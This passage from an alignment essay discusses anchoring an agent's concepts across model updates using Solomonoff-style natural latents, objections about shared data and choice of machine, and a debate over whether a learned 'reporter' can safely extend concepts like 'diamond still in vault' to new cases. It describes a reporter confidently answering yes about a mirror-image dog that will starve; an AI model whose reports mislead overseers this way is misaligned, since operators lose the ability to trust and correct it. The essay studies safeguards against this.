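Wentworth suggested addressing the problem of agreement with a version of natural latents that doesn't use probabilities. It comes from the theory of Solomonoff induction, an idealized learning method that favors the shortest computer program that reproduces the data. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* defines it for a list of records, such as descriptions of the drinks in a bar. A string satisfies mediation if the string, plus a separate remainder for each record, is about the shortest description of all the records together. It satisfies redundancy if, for any single record, the string plus a remainder is about the shortest description of that record alone. A short program can then compute any redundant string from any mediating one.

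The agent's old and new models share a past, which makes that past appealing as a basis for a boundary. Both have the same log of pictures and site plans from before the update, even if their predictions differ.

One participant in the 2025 discussion doubted that this gets around the problem, because it requires both agents to have observed the same data. An agent can use knowledge the other lacks, but the length of that knowledge counts towards the error. A correction to the site plan might add a few dozen bits, but a large change of concepts, such as learning a theory of chemistry, would add far more and make the guarantee too weak to protect a label that carries a single bit.

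The agents must also use the same universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, because the choice of machine affects which description is shortest. No program can compute the shortest description in general. Defenders of Solomonoff's approach reply that predictions from different machines converge given enough data, and that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations don't always converge. Real agents can only use approximations, so an operator can't assume that the choice of machine will stop mattering with more data.

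### Would an automatic anchor prove too much?

Some alignment researchers doubt that any automatic method could extend human concepts to unfamiliar situations with a guarantee of safety. They consider a system that predicts what will happen and a "reporter" that reads the system's internal computations to answer a question, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The reporter learns from easy cases, which people can label perfectly. The researchers require the training method to produce a reporter that never wrongly answers yes, though it may wrongly answer no, and that correctly answers yes in at least one case beyond the easy ones.

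These demands look modest, but the method can be repeated. Each new yes is certain to be right, so we can add it to the easy cases and then search for another reporter that answers a few more. If the search for suitable predictors never fails, the process stops only when it has answered every case.

The researchers think this is too good to be true, because extending a concept often depends on what people value. Suppose a robot surgeon rebuilds a dog as its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. A mirror-image diamond would still be a good diamond. To tell that the change matters for the dog but not for the diamond, a system needs information about what people want from each. The easy cases contained only answers to factual questions, so the researchers ask where that information would have come from. They haven't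 found a formal contradiction, and they don't deny that people could find their concepts in a network by studying it piece by piece.

One reply was that the reporter doesn't need an answer for every case. It could output "ambiguous" when the diamond has been taken apart and reassembled, and a planner could use only plans that get a clear yes. Another reply was that the argument shifts from questions with objective answers to questions whose meaning is in dispute, which nobody should expect a reporter to answer. A third was that the repetition might stop by itself at some set of cases that clearly don't go too far. The researchers answered that knowing where to stop already requires knowing people's values, since geometry doesn't explain why rotating a dog is harmless and reflecting it is fatal.

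The replies are strong for a task boundary, where stopping early only leaves some work unfinished. The greenhouse agent can treat every ambiguous place as outside the boundary. The mirrored dog is a harder case because it doesn't look ambiguous, so a reporter might confidently label it healthy.

The re-anchoring procedure works here only if the operator chooses the right observables. If X₁ is a vet's examination and X₂ is an X-ray, both look normal, so the test passes and the dog starves. If X₂ is instead whether the dog is still eating well a month later, a model that captures the chemistry predicts that X₁ and X₂ will disagree, and the agent stops to ask before it operates. The operator can therefore supply knowledge of values by choosing what to check, and can think to check whether the dog is eating without having heard of mirror-image molecules.
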